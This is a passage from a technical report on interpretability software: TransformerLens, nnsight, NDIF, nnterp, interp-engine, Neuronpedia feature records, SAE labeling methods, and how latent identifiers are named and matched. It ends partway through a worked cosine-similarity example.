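Meyer listed a general wrapper around Hugging Face models among several possible solutions, and thought it very likely that none would be the final answer. Version 3.0 uses such a wrapper, which runs the original Hugging Face code and attaches hook points to it through an adapter. The adapter describes how one architecture's parts correspond to TransformerLens' standard parts. Developers now write one adapter per architecture instead of rebuilding each model. Larson, Meyer's successor, says version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families, compared with 48 architectures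 in version 3.0.

nnsight has wrapped the original code from the start. This avoids copying errors, but it means that a change by Hugging Face can break an experiment. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes a case from version 4.54 of `transformers`. Layers in Llama and Qwen models had previously returned a tuple, a short list whose first item was the activation. In the new version they returned the activation itself, and many interpretability experiments silently went wrong.

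It is easy to see how this could happen without an error message. Suppose a script runs 32 prompts together and sets a layer's activation to zero with this line:

```python
model.model.layers[5].output[0][:] = 0
```

In the old version, `output[0]` was the first item of the tuple, and it held the activations for all 32 prompts. In the new version, `output[0]` holds only the first prompt's activations. The script still runs, but it changes the activations for just that prompt. If the researcher then averages over all 32 prompts, the layer will seem to matter much less than it does.

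This kind of change doesn't affect a rebuilt model, because the library's developers control the code. Wrapping still looks like the better choice for most work, because most people run Hugging Face's version and a library with 9,000 models can't keep its own copy of each architecture up to date. But a script is reproducible only if its author records the versions of both `transformers` and the interpretability library.

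A wrapped model may also run differently from Hugging Face's default. Fast implementations of attention never store the full table of how much each token attends to each other token, so a hook can't read it. TransformerLens' *supported_architectures package* therefore uses a slower implementation, called "eager", that stores the table.

### Why the same code can return different numbers

TransformerLens 2 also rewrote a model's weights when it loaded them. This step, called weight processing, makes the model's parts easier to interpret without changing its predictions. Version 3 processes the weights only if the user asks, so a script can return different numbers after an upgrade even though both versions are correct.

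One of the steps deals with layer normalization. GPT-2 normalizes the residual stream before each layer reads it. It subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale $w$ and offset $b$:

$$\text{LN}(x) = w \odot z + b, \qquad z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\text{var}(x) + \epsilon}}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The next layer multiplies the result by a matrix $W$ and adds an offset $c$. Folding moves the scale and offset into that layer:

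$$W(w \odot z + b) + c = \big(W\,\text{diag}(w)\big)\,z + (Wb + c)$$

For example, let $z = (1, -1)$, $w = (2, 3)$ and $b = (0, 1)$, and let the next layer have a single row of weights, $(4, 5)$, with $c = 0$. The original model computes $\text{LN}(x) = (2, -2)$ and then $4 \times 2 + 5 \times (-2) = -2$. The folded model has weights $(8, 15)$ and offset 5, and computes $8 - 15 + 5 = -2$. The result is the same, but a researcher who reads the activation between the two steps gets $(2, -2)$ from one model and $(1, -1)$ from the other.

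A second step centers everything that the model writes to the residual stream, by subtracting its mean. If the residual stream at some token is $(5, 1, 3)$ in the raw model, it is $(2, -2, 0)$ in the processed one. Every layer subtracts the mean before reading anyway, so the difference never reaches the output. (This doesn't work for models that use RMSNorm, a variant of layer normalization that skips the subtraction.)

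The third step centers the logits by subtracting their mean. TransformerLens' *weight_processing module* documentation explains that a component may add the same amount to every logit, which has no effect on the model's predictions but can look like a contribution to the right answer. Centering turns logits of $(5, 3, 1)$ into $(2, 0, -2)$ and leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences between logits.

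In the last step, TransformerLens moves constants from the individual attention heads to the layer as a whole. This works because the weights with which a head reads from different tokens always add up to 1, so a constant in what the head reads becomes a constant in what it writes. The move changes each head's output but not the heads' combined effect.

This processing mostly does not affect the patching experiment, which measures the difference between two logits. Centering leaves that difference unchanged, and the result would be the same even if the researcher patched an activation from a processed copy of GPT-2 into a raw one. The processing could change the results of a paper that reported the logit of " Rome" by itself or ran an SAE on the residual stream. An SAE does not subtract the mean of its input, so one trained on activations like $(2, -2, 0)$ may report different latents when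 it receives $(5, 1, 3)$.

TransformerLens' migration guide calls this the biggest change in behavior. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading a model restores the old processing. The guide recommends it for any analysis that depends on the processed weights, such as splitting a logit into each component's contribution.

In theory, processing never changes a prediction, but computers round numbers, and some models magnify the rounding errors. A mixture-of-experts model has several alternative MLPs in each block and sends each token to only a few of them. If two MLPs score almost equally, a tiny error can change which one is used. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports logit errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002 in half-precision tests on Mixtral, a model of this type. It recommends skipping the processing or using more precise numbers.

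### Running the experiment on another machine

GPT-2 fits on a laptop, but a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that model size was influencing which models researchers studied. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%.

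"NNsight and NDIF: Democratizing Access to Open-Weight Foundation Model Internals" proposes separating the experiment from the machine that runs the model. PyTorch treats a model's computation as a graph, in which values flow from one operation to the next. The paper describes an experiment as a second, smaller graph, called an intervention graph, which connects to the first by two kinds of edge. A getter carries a value from the model to the experiment, and a setter carries one back.

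In the patching experiment, a getter takes the output of block 8 on the source prompt. The experiment's own operation picks out the last token's activation, and a setter puts it into the run on the target prompt, where it feeds into block 9. The combined graph must not contain a loop. For example, a researcher can't take an activation from block 10 and insert it at block 8 of the same run, because block 10 depends on block 8's output.

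The intervention graph doesn't contain the model, so a researcher can save the graph, track its versions and send it to another computer. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a public service that keeps large models loaded, including Llama 3.1 405B, and runs users' experiments on them. The nnsight script above would need a few small edits to run there, mainly changing the model name and the name for block 8 to match the hosted model, and adding `remote=True` to each call to `trace`.

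Many NDIF users can share one copy of a model because the system allows only approved operations and blocks direct changes to the weights. Garçon, an earlier internal tool at Anthropic, let users run any code, so each user needed a separate copy.

nnsight no longer works quite as the paper describes. The paper's version recorded the operations as a graph and ran them later, whereas the current one runs the researcher's code in a thread beside the model. The separation itself has survived, since nnsight's documentation still promises that the same code will run on a laptop or on NDIF.

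Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also measured speed, using activation patching as the test. They ran a batch of 32 examples on a machine with four H100 GPUs, and compared nnsight with TransformerLens and two smaller libraries, pyvene and baukit. The times are in seconds:

| Library | Loading GPT2-XL | Loading Llama 3.1 8B | Patching GPT2-XL | Patching Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.352 |
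| pyvene | 3.1 | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.332 |
| nnsight | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.335 |

They conclude that the libraries are about equally fast, except that TransformerLens takes about three times as long to load a model, probably because it processes the weights. TransformerLens was also nearly three times slower at patching GPT2-XL, but not at patching the larger models. These figures are for its old design. Version 3 skips the processing by default, so it may well load models faster.

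They then compared NDIF with running nnsight on a rented or university cluster, for models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On the cluster, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. On NDIF it was close to zero because the service had already loaded the model, though sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay. NDIF was faster for models of 3 billion parameters or more. This advantage applies only to models that NDIF hosts. It matters most for short experiments, because someone who loads a model once and uses it all day hardly notices the loading time.

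The last comparison was with Petals, a service that splits a large model among volunteers' computers. NDIF and Petals generated ordinary text at about the same speed, but NDIF was much faster at patching because it changes the activations where the model is. Petals has to send them to the researcher's computer, wait for the change, and send them back.

Neither service helps with closed models such as Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that companies could offer the same kind of access without revealing their weights.

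### One set of names for many models

nnsight keeps each model's original names, so a script for GPT-2 needs editing before it works on Llama. nnterp, a small library by Clément Dumas, adds standard names on top of nnsight. In the patching script, `model.transformer.h[8].output` becomes `model.layers_output[8]`, which works on more than 50 models. It also returns the activation whether or not the underlying layer wraps it in a tuple.

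nnterp runs a few quick tests each time it loads a model. It checks that activations have the right shape and that changing them affects the output. If the user wants to read attention weights, it also checks that they add up to 1 for each token. According to Dumas, these tests caught the problem with `transformers` 4.54 on the first day. Dumas still calls them "sanity checks rather than formal correctness guarantees".

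For example, the test can miss an error in the attention weights. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* warns that a model might modify these weights after nnterp reads them. The weights nnterp had read would still add up to 1 and pass the test, but they would not be the weights that the model used.

The newest of these tools, interp-engine, comes from Neuronpedia, which uses it to run its website. Lin (2026) announced it in August, in *Introducing: interp-engine*, with 34 standard hook points for models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. Lin built it on vLLM, a program companies use to serve language models to many users at once. On a large model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it handles over 40 times as much work as Hugging Face's code in the same time. In a single-task demonstration, it was about seven times faster, with the same output.

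vLLM gets much of its speed from its own versions of the models. interp-engine therefore brings back the risk that TransformerLens 3 had just removed, that the model a researcher studies differs slightly from the original. This makes comparisons with the original much more important.

### What the checks cover

The basic check is to run the same text through the library and through Hugging Face's code and compare the logits. They rarely match exactly, because rounding depends on the order in which a program adds numbers. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* says that with ordinary 32-bit numbers the largest difference is typically below 0.00005, and that a difference of 0.0001 or more is suspicious.

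A small bug can look just like rounding error, so the guide recommends repeating the comparison with 64-bit numbers. A difference of 0.0002 shrinks by a factor of about a hundred million if it came from rounding, but stays the same if it came from a bug. For 16-bit numbers, which researchers often use to save memory, the guide treats differences of up to 0.01 as normal. That is 200 times the 32-bit figure, so a bug that would stand out in 32-bit numbers could go unnoticed in 16-bit ones.

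When the logits disagree, a developer compares the two versions one component at a time to find the first difference. The guide lists common causes, such as a wrong setting for how the model encodes token positions or a missing scale factor on Gemma's token embeddings.

TransformerLens 3 has a standard series of tests for checking its version of a model. According to the *main_benchmark module* documentation, the series first compares the new version with Hugging Face's, then with the TransformerLens 2 version, both with and without weight processing. Finally, it uses GPT-2 Medium to assess whether the generated text is readable.

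TransformerLens can support a model without having tested it. By default, its *verify_models module* tests the ten most-downloaded untested models of each architecture. With 48 architectures, one run covers at most 480 models, or about 5% of the 9,000 supported. Models of the same architecture share an adapter, so a successful test of one is some evidence that the others work. A public table, *TransformerBridge Models*, has a column for the date each model passed.

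Lin checked more than 50 models in interp-engine against Hugging Face and other interpretability engines, found several wrong outputs in the other engines, and helped fix them. The comparison scripts are public, so anyone can repeat the tests. But the announcement doesn't name the engines or describe the errors, so researchers can't tell from it whether their own earlier results were affected. The Lean developers' account of their kernel bug was much more useful here, because it explained what had gone wrong and which programs had accepted the false proof.

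Matching logits don't show that the hook points are in the right places, either. TransformerLens' guide to its hook names lists `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` twice, once as the residual stream after the attention layer and once as the new name for the attention layer's output. If the residual stream is $x$ and the attention layer adds $a$, the first is $x + a$ and the second is $a$. A researcher who mistook one for the other would get a wrong result even if the model's logits were perfect.

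These tests can show at most that a library computes the right numbers, and a researcher can still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Suppose the researcher repeats the patching experiment at block 11, the last block of GPT-2. Every correct library will show the prediction switching completely to that of the source prompt. The same switch would happen with any pair of prompts and any transformer, because the logits at the last token depend only on the residual stream leaving the last block at that token. The result is therefore not evidence that block 11 stores the location of the Colosseum.

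## What do the feature catalogs hold?

After reading an activation correctly, a researcher still has to work out what it represents. An SAE reduces the activation to a short list of numbered latents, and a feature catalog such as Neuronpedia stores what other people have measured and guessed about each latent.

### One record, field by field

Latent 79085 in a dictionary for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is a fairly ordinary entry. Neuronpedia's page for it includes these fields:

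| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B (base version) |
| Dictionary | `17-llamascope-res-131k` |
| Index | 79085 |
| Label | "references to datasets and their usability" |
| Labeling method | `oai_token-act-pair` |
| Labeling model | `gpt-4o-mini` |
| Text sample | 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, from SlimPajama |
| Density | 0.004% |
| Promoted tokens | "urat", " data", "bash", "weet", "otten", ".data" and four more |
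| Suppressed tokens | "ardown", "asser", " rev", " gettext" and six more |

The latent's address consists of its model, dictionary and index, written `llama3.1-8b@17-llamascope-res-131k:79085` in the format of Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* guide. The dictionary's name gives its layer (17, the eighteenth of 32), suite (Llama Scope), input (the residual stream) and approximate size (131,072 latents). The index is only a position in the dictionary, so latent 79086 probably has nothing to do with datasets.

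Neuronpedia fills in the rest of the record by running the model and the dictionary over a sample of text. It keeps the excerpts in which the latent is most active, and these top activating texts are usually the most informative part of a record. For example, latent 3 in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary is labeled "adjust", and one of its top excerpts mentions a container that "does get adjusted".

Density is the share of tokens on which the latent is active. The sample for latent 79085 has $24{,}576 \times 128 \approx 3.1$ million tokens. If Neuronpedia measured the density on this sample, the latent was active on about 126 of them. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced these dictionaries, reports about 50 active latents per token in its tests. With 131,072 latents, the average density would be $50 / 131{,}072 \approx 0.038\%$, roughly ten times the density of latent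 79085.

The promoted and suppressed tokens come from the dictionary and the model's weights, without any text. If $d$ is the latent's decoder direction and $u_t$ is the list of weights with which the model's final step scores token $t$, the latent's direct effect on that token is

$$u_t \cdot d$$

This value is 0.07 for " data". Ignoring the model's final normalization, an activation of 10 would add 0.7 to the logit of " data". The tokens " data", ".data" and " publicly" fit the label, but "urat" and "weet" don't, and their values are just as high. This is only weak evidence against the label, because the calculation leaves out the 14 later blocks, and the latent may have most of its effect through them.

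A record can also include the dictionary's settings. For latent 10965 in a smaller Llama Scope dictionary, Neuronpedia lists the hook point, `blocks.26.hook_resid_post` (an older name for TransformerLens 3's `blocks.26.hook_out`), and a training context of 1,024 tokens. The record's excerpts come from prompts of only 128 tokens, so a latent that activates only deep into a long document may have no good examples.

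The text sample also varies between suites. For a latent in Gemma 3 4B, Neuronpedia took 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each from two collections of chatbot conversations, for a total of about 122 million tokens, 39 times as many as for the Llama latent. A density of 0.004% on chats is therefore not directly comparable to the same density on ordinary web pages.

Visitors can add to a latent's record by testing the latent on their own text, writing another label, voting on existing labels, commenting, or putting the latent on a list. Nobody has commented on latent 79085 or added it to a list.

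### How a language model writes the label

The labeling method for latent 79085, `oai_token-act-pair`, follows work that OpenAI published in 2023. The labeling model receives the top excerpts as a list of tokens, each paired with the latent's activation. An excerpt might look like this (the numbers are invented):

```
the      0
public   2
dataset  10
is       1
free     3
```

The prompt then includes an instruction to describe briefly what activates the latent. Given several excerpts like this one, a model could well generate "references to datasets and their usability".

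This method doesn't show the labeling model which tokens the latent promotes, so the label can miss the latent's effect on the output. Latent 26625 in another dictionary is labeled "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities", but according to Neuronpedia it promotes " example", " typical", " sample" and the Turkish word for "example". Both may be correct, since software manuals often give examples, but someone who read only the label would not guess which tokens the latent promotes.

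Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, introduced a method called `np_max-act-logits` to fix this. It shows the labeling model several lists:

- the tokens on which the latent is most active
- the tokens that come immediately after them
- the tokens that the latent promotes most
- the excerpts themselves, cut to 24 tokens around the peak

The new method includes the list of following tokens because many latents respond to varied text but predict one particular continuation. In one example, every token after the peak was "8". The old method, even with the much stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet, labeled this latent "citation numbers", while the new one labeled it "say 8". The latent's promoted tokens were unrelated to the number 8, so they would not have helped. Promoted tokens did help with another latent, which the old method described as a mix of locations, political words and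 code. That latent's promoted tokens were all cities, and the new method labeled it "cities".

The new method is also meant to produce short labels. It cut one latent's description from 23 words to "sounds". Lin warns that such short labels, based mostly on lists of tokens, may miss subtle patterns in longer texts, but had not yet found an example.

Two labeling models can give the same latent different labels even when they use the same method. On the page for Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labels latent 1 of a Gemma 2 2B dictionary "con", and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano labels it "science/tech". Both labels fit the excerpt, which is from a medical paper whose study population was "non-consecutively included". For a latent in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku both gave the label "consciousness".

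A later method, Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, gives the labeling model fewer instructions and relies more on its intelligence. The method's page shows a recent label, for latent 262094 in a Gemma 3 27B dictionary, that is hundreds of words long. The labeling model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote out its reasoning, including its instructions to use 3 to 20 words, and stopped at "Let's reconsider" without giving an answer. A simple length limit would have caught both this label and a similar one on Neuronpedia for latent 207779 in a different layer.

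Labels also depend on the labeling model's prior assumptions about the data. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes an OpenAI model trained only on Python code. The usual methods kept giving its neurons labels like "snippets of code", which applied to all of its training data. A new prompt written for Python produced more specific labels, such as "for loop and its iterable".

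Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, call many of the choices behind a label "vibes-based", including how the prompt is worded and which data is selected. They tried to avoid these choices with natural language autoencoders, models from Anthropic that translate an activation directly into text. Feeding in a latent's direction instead of an activation sometimes produced a reasonable label, though they say they have no idea why.

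Catalogs use small labeling models mainly to save money. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At the Llama rate, labeling 64 million latents would cost about $55,000. Human volunteers could not realistically label that many, since a person spending one minute on each would need more than 120 years, working nonstop.

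### How SAELens finds a dictionary

A record is enough for looking up a latent, but an experiment usually needs the dictionary itself. SAELens loads one like this:

```python
import sae_lens

dictionary = sae_lens.SAE.from_pretrained(
    release="gemma-2-2b-res-matryoshka-dc",
    sae_id="blocks.0.hook_resid_post")

latents = dictionary.encode(activations)
```

The activations can come from TransformerLens, nnsight or plain PyTorch hooks, as long as they have the right size. The result has one number for each latent at each token.

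SAELens knows where to look because it keeps a registry, a text file that anyone can propose additions to. Neuronpedia's instructions for contributors include this example, shortened here:

```yaml
gemma-2-2b-res-matryoshka-dc:
  model: gemma-2-2b
  repo_id: chanind/gemma-2-2b-batch-topk-matryoshka-saes-w-32k-l0-40
  saes:
  - id: blocks.0.hook_resid_post
    path: standard/blocks.0.hook_resid_post
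    neuronpedia: gemma-2-2b/0-matryoshka-res-dc
```

The top line is the release name that a user types. SAELens looks up that name, reads the Hugging Face repository from `repo_id`, and downloads the files at `path`. If another library produced the dictionary, the entry can also name a function that converts the dictionary's format.

The `neuronpedia` line connects the dictionary to the catalog. If latent 500 is active in a researcher's experiment, its record is at index 500 under the address on that line. This is useful because the same dictionary often has several names. For example, "Llama Scope" uses `L17R-32x` for the dictionary that Neuronpedia calls `17-llamascope-res-131k`.

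The contributor then generates the records with a program called SAEDashboard, which takes from half an hour to a few hours. The instructions suggest using 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, the same as in the record for latent 79085. The contributor has to email Neuronpedia to get the results onto the public site. The instructions mention no review of the labels, whereas a maintainer must approve a theorem before it can enter Mathlib.

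### Who supplies the dictionaries

In late November 2026, Neuronpedia's home page listed 43 models, more than five terabytes of data and a search over 50 million latents. The search probably doesn't cover everything, because Lin had already counted more than 60 million latents and similar units in March 2025, and the Gemma Scope 2 suite has since added more than 64 million.

Google DeepMind has contributed the most to these catalogs. Its first suite, Gemma Scope, covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that training the suite took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, and that the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Few academic groups have the resources to do this, which is a good reason to share the results.

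Gemma Scope 2 is much larger. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs and transcoders trained on every layer of Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The work involved about 110 petabytes of data and more than a trillion trained parameters, according to Google DeepMind (2025). *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 64 million latents across ten models, a base version and a chat version of each size. The suite offers several dictionaries for the same layer, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends that most people use the ones with 262,000 latents, of which about 30 to 60 are active at a time.

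Llama Scope, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, has 256 dictionaries for a single model. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and He and colleagues trained dictionaries of four kinds in each: for the residual stream, the attention output, the MLP output, and transcoders. Each kind comes in two sizes, with 32,768 and 131,072 latents. The total is

$$32 \times 4 \times (32{,}768 + 131{,}072) \approx 21 \text{ million latents}$$

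They hoped that the suite would become a common language for researchers and save others from training their own.

Other suppliers cover much less of each model. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025) describes one dictionary for each model, at layer 50 of the 70B model and layer 19 of the 8B model. In May 2026, Neuronpedia added dictionaries from Qwen Scope, Alibaba's suite for its own models, that cover one middle layer in each of three Qwen 3.5 models. OpenAI supplied dictionaries for GPT-2. Independent researchers have contributed many of the rest. Joseph Bloom trained the widely used GPT-2 dictionaries whose names end in `res-jb`, Adam Karvonen covered four Qwen 3 models, and Andy Arditi covered OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b.

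This uneven coverage limits what researchers can study. They can follow a computation through Gemma 3 layer by layer and look up latents at each step. In Llama 3.3 70B, Goodfire's dictionary shows which features are present at layer 50 of 80, but not how the earlier layers computed them.

Besides latents, Neuronpedia has records for 8.6 million MLP neurons in ten models and more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models, according to its *Introduction*. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, the neuron records may outlast the rest of the catalog.

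### From image neurons to a public database

Catalogs of this kind are older than SAEs. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes OpenAI Microscope, a website that had pictures for every unit of several image-recognition networks. A program adjusted each picture to activate one unit as strongly as possible, so visitors could see that a unit responded strongly to, for example, curves or dog faces.

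Language models have no such pictures, so a catalog of their features needs written descriptions. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. Willison notes in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* that OpenAI then grouped similar descriptions and had GPT-4 name the groups. Later that year Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* with an online browser for its learned directions. Callum McDougall, then an independent researcher, reproduced the browser's layout in open-source code, and Neuronpedia built its own pages on that code.

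Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for GPT-2's neurons. It soon became a role-playing game in which players earned points for describing neurons. Lin reports that players submitted more than 10,000 descriptions, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. He planned to train a better labeling model on them. In early 2024 he closed the game because it served only one narrow research question, and turned the site into a service for researchers who work with SAEs.

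Lin released Neuronpedia's code and data on March 31, 2025, so anyone can now run a private copy with their own model and dictionaries. In November 2026 the site returned to neurons, its original subject, and added most of its neuron records, along with 1.3 million descriptions from outside researchers.

### What outsiders can download, and what stays closed

A program can fetch any single record through Neuronpedia's public interface. The site's *API and Exports* page also offers complete downloads for some dictionaries and says the team can usually export others within 48 hours of an email. A download includes the top activating texts, labels and other data, so a research group could keep a copy even if the site closed.

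Neuronpedia's code has the MIT license, which lets people copy, change and sell it if they keep the copyright notice. Decode, the organization behind Neuronpedia and SAELens, applies the license to the data too, in a diagram on its fundraising page that reads "MIT-licensed code + data". A license file in each download would be much clearer. The license doesn't cover the models, whose makers set their own terms.

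Closed models are a larger gap. He and colleagues compare their suite with earlier work on large models:

| Model | Model's weights | Layers covered | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Public | All | 32,000 and 128,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Public | All | 16,000 to 1 million |
| GPT-4 | Closed | One, five-sixths of the way through | 128,000 to 16 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Closed | The middle one | 1 million to 34 million |

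The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has more latents than all 256 Llama Scope dictionaries together. But nobody outside Anthropic can run it on new text, because that requires the model's activations. Outsiders can see only the examples that Anthropic chose to publish. Similarly, readers can explore Anthropic's attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku on Neuronpedia, which displays them next to graphs for open models, but they can't change a word of the prompt and see how the graph changes.

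### An index of papers and tools

Feature records don't show which papers a newcomer should read or whether anyone has repeated an experiment. In April 2026 Neuronpedia opened a separate index for this information, the Interpretability Explorer. Lin and colleagues explain that AI has made interpretability tools cheap to build, often with a few dollars and a good prompt, but the results are scattered and hard to find.

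The Explorer is a map of topics. Under "circuit tracing", for example, a visitor can find papers, software, notebooks and follow-up work. Visitors can add a missing item with one click, and editors organize the submissions, which can be anything from a dataset to a YouTube video. Every item has its own link.

Lin and colleagues also plan to list replications made with Zach Goldfine's program, which helps an AI agent repeat a published experiment on open models and report the results in a standard form. Goldfine's first attempt was a draft replication, on six models, of an Anthropic paper about emotion concepts. Listing replications could be very useful because readers would see the original paper and the attempts to replicate it in one place. However, the replications would be listed by paper, so if one showed that a latent had the wrong label, someone would still have to correct that latent's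 record by hand.

### No place for a claim

The correction would also fit poorly in the record, because a label is a phrase and it isn't clear what would make it true. The label "References to datasets and their usability" could mean that latent 79085 is active only on such text, that it is active on all such text, or that the model uses it to write about datasets.

Each of these claims needs a different experiment. A researcher could check whether the latent is active only on such text by reading a random selection of the 126 or so tokens that activate it. They could check whether it responds to all such text by writing new sentences about datasets and counting how many it misses. They would have to change the latent's activation and watch the output to find out whether the model uses it for writing. A latent could easily pass one test and fail another. In Lean these claims would be separate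 theorems with separate proofs, but Neuronpedia has only one label field for all of them.

The records also have no field for evidence. Suppose someone writes 200 sentences about datasets and finds the latent active on 150 of them. They can report this in a comment, but comments are free text, with no set place for the sentences, the software versions or the activation level that counted as active. A program therefore can't reliably collect such results from many records. Some labels have a numerical score, but it comes from an automatic test of the label, not from experiments like this one.

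When labels disagree, Neuronpedia lists them together. GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled latent 18608 in one of Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries "descriptions related to movement or progression", and GPT-4o mini labeled it "variations of the word 'drift' in various contexts". Readers can't see whether anyone has checked which label is better, though they might guess it's the more specific one.

A visitor could easily settle the dispute between "con" and "science/tech" by typing a sentence about a con artist into the test box, then one about physics that doesn't contain the letters "con". If the latent activated only on the first, "science/tech" would be wrong. The visitor could then vote for "con", but the vote would not record the test sentences, and "science/tech" would stay on the page.

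## Do identifiers stay fixed, and do they pick out the same feature?

Two researchers who disagree about a label first need to know that they are looking at the same latent. If they use the same dictionary, they can check this by comparing Neuronpedia addresses, provided the names in the addresses keep their meaning. If they use different dictionaries, they need to find out whether two latents represent the same feature, which they can't tell from the addresses.

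### One dictionary, several names

Joseph Bloom trained a dictionary of 24,576 latents on the residual stream entering block 8 of GPT-2. Anyone who works with it will meet the dictionary, or the place it reads from, under at least five names:

| Where | Name |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | `gpt2-small/8-res-jb` |
| SAELens | release `gpt2-small-res-jb`, id `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` |
| Hugging Face | `jbloom/GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted/blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` |
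| TransformerLens 3 (hook point) | `blocks.8.hook_in` |
| nnsight (hook point) | `transformer.h[7].output` |

According to Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* guide, the parts of a Neuronpedia address stand for the model, layer, description and author, so `8-res-jb` means layer 8, residual stream, Joseph Bloom. The nnsight name contains a 7 because the stream entering block 8 is the stream leaving block 7. Neuronpedia's layer numbers are also inconsistent with each other. The 8 in `8-res-jb` refers to the stream entering block 8, but the 0 in `0-matryoshka-res-dc`, a Gemma dictionary, refers to the stream leaving block 0. A researcher who applied one rule to both would read an activation from the wrong side of a block and get no error message, because the activations on both sides have the same length.

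For this dictionary, the SAELens id is a hook point, but Bloom and Chanin (2024) warned users in the SAELens documentation that it "won't always be a hook point". A newer id in the documentation, `layer_12/width_16k/canonical`, looks more like a folder path.

The warning matters more now that TransformerLens 3 has renamed its hook points. The old name `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` still works as an alias for `blocks.8.hook_in`. Larson expects to keep the aliases throughout version 3 but says he may remove them in version 4. He also plans to replace short model names such as `gpt2` with full ones such as `openai-community/gpt2` in the next major version.

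If the aliases are removed, SAELens should still find Bloom's dictionary, because it uses the id only to look up files. A script that also passes the id to TransformerLens as a hook name would fail. The hook point in Neuronpedia's record for latent 2995, also `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`, would be out of date too. Both problems are easy to fix with a table of old and new names, which TransformerLens already publishes. Mathlib handles its renamed theorems in much the same way.

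An identifier that still works after its meaning changes does more harm than one that stops working. In TransformerLens, `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` can return different numbers after an upgrade from version 2 to version 3, because version 3 no longer processes the weights by default. Users of Bloom's dictionary therefore need to know whether Bloom trained it on activations from a model with processed or unprocessed weights.

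None of the five names includes a version, either. If someone replaced the files in the Hugging Face repository, the same address for latent 2995 could refer to a different latent. Hugging Face stores its repositories in Git, so a researcher can cite the commit, as a project that depends on Mathlib does.

Describing a latent in prose is riskier than giving its address, because the description can fit more than one dictionary. Neuronpedia also hosts `8-res_fs24576-jb`, which Bloom trained for a separate experiment. It has the same model, hook point and number of latents as `8-res-jb`, so a paper that mentions "latent 195 of the 24,576-latent dictionary at block 8 of GPT-2" could mean either of two unrelated latents.

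### Labels that change at a fixed address

In November 2025 Neuronpedia refreshed many of its Gemma Scope labels, using a new method and newer labeling models. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* lists the affected dictionaries, which cover 13 layers across three models at two sizes each and contain about 1.6 million latents in total. The page addresses stayed the same, so a paper from early 2025 may quote a label that is no longer at the top of the page it cites.

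Neuronpedia did not announce whether the old Gemma Scope labels would remain available. It could have kept them when it added the new ones, since a record can hold several labels. For example, Neuronpedia's page for latent 768 in Bloom's dictionary shows three.

Anyone who saved one of Neuronpedia's downloads before November 2025 still has the old text. For everyone else, it helps if a paper quotes the labeling method and model with the label, since Neuronpedia displays both.

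### How to match latents

The numbering of a dictionary's latents is arbitrary. If someone shuffled the latents, keeping each encoder row with its decoder direction, the dictionary would compute the same reconstructions. Researchers therefore compare two dictionaries by their latents' directions rather than their numbers.

The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions:

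$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose two dictionaries have three latents each, with these directions and cosines:

| | $b_1 = (0.96, 0.28, 0)$ | $b_2 = (0, 0.96, 0.28)$ | $b_3 = (0.8, 0, 0.6)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ | 0.96 | 0 | 0.80 |
| $a_2 = (0, 1, 0)$ | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0 |
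| $a_3 = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$ | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

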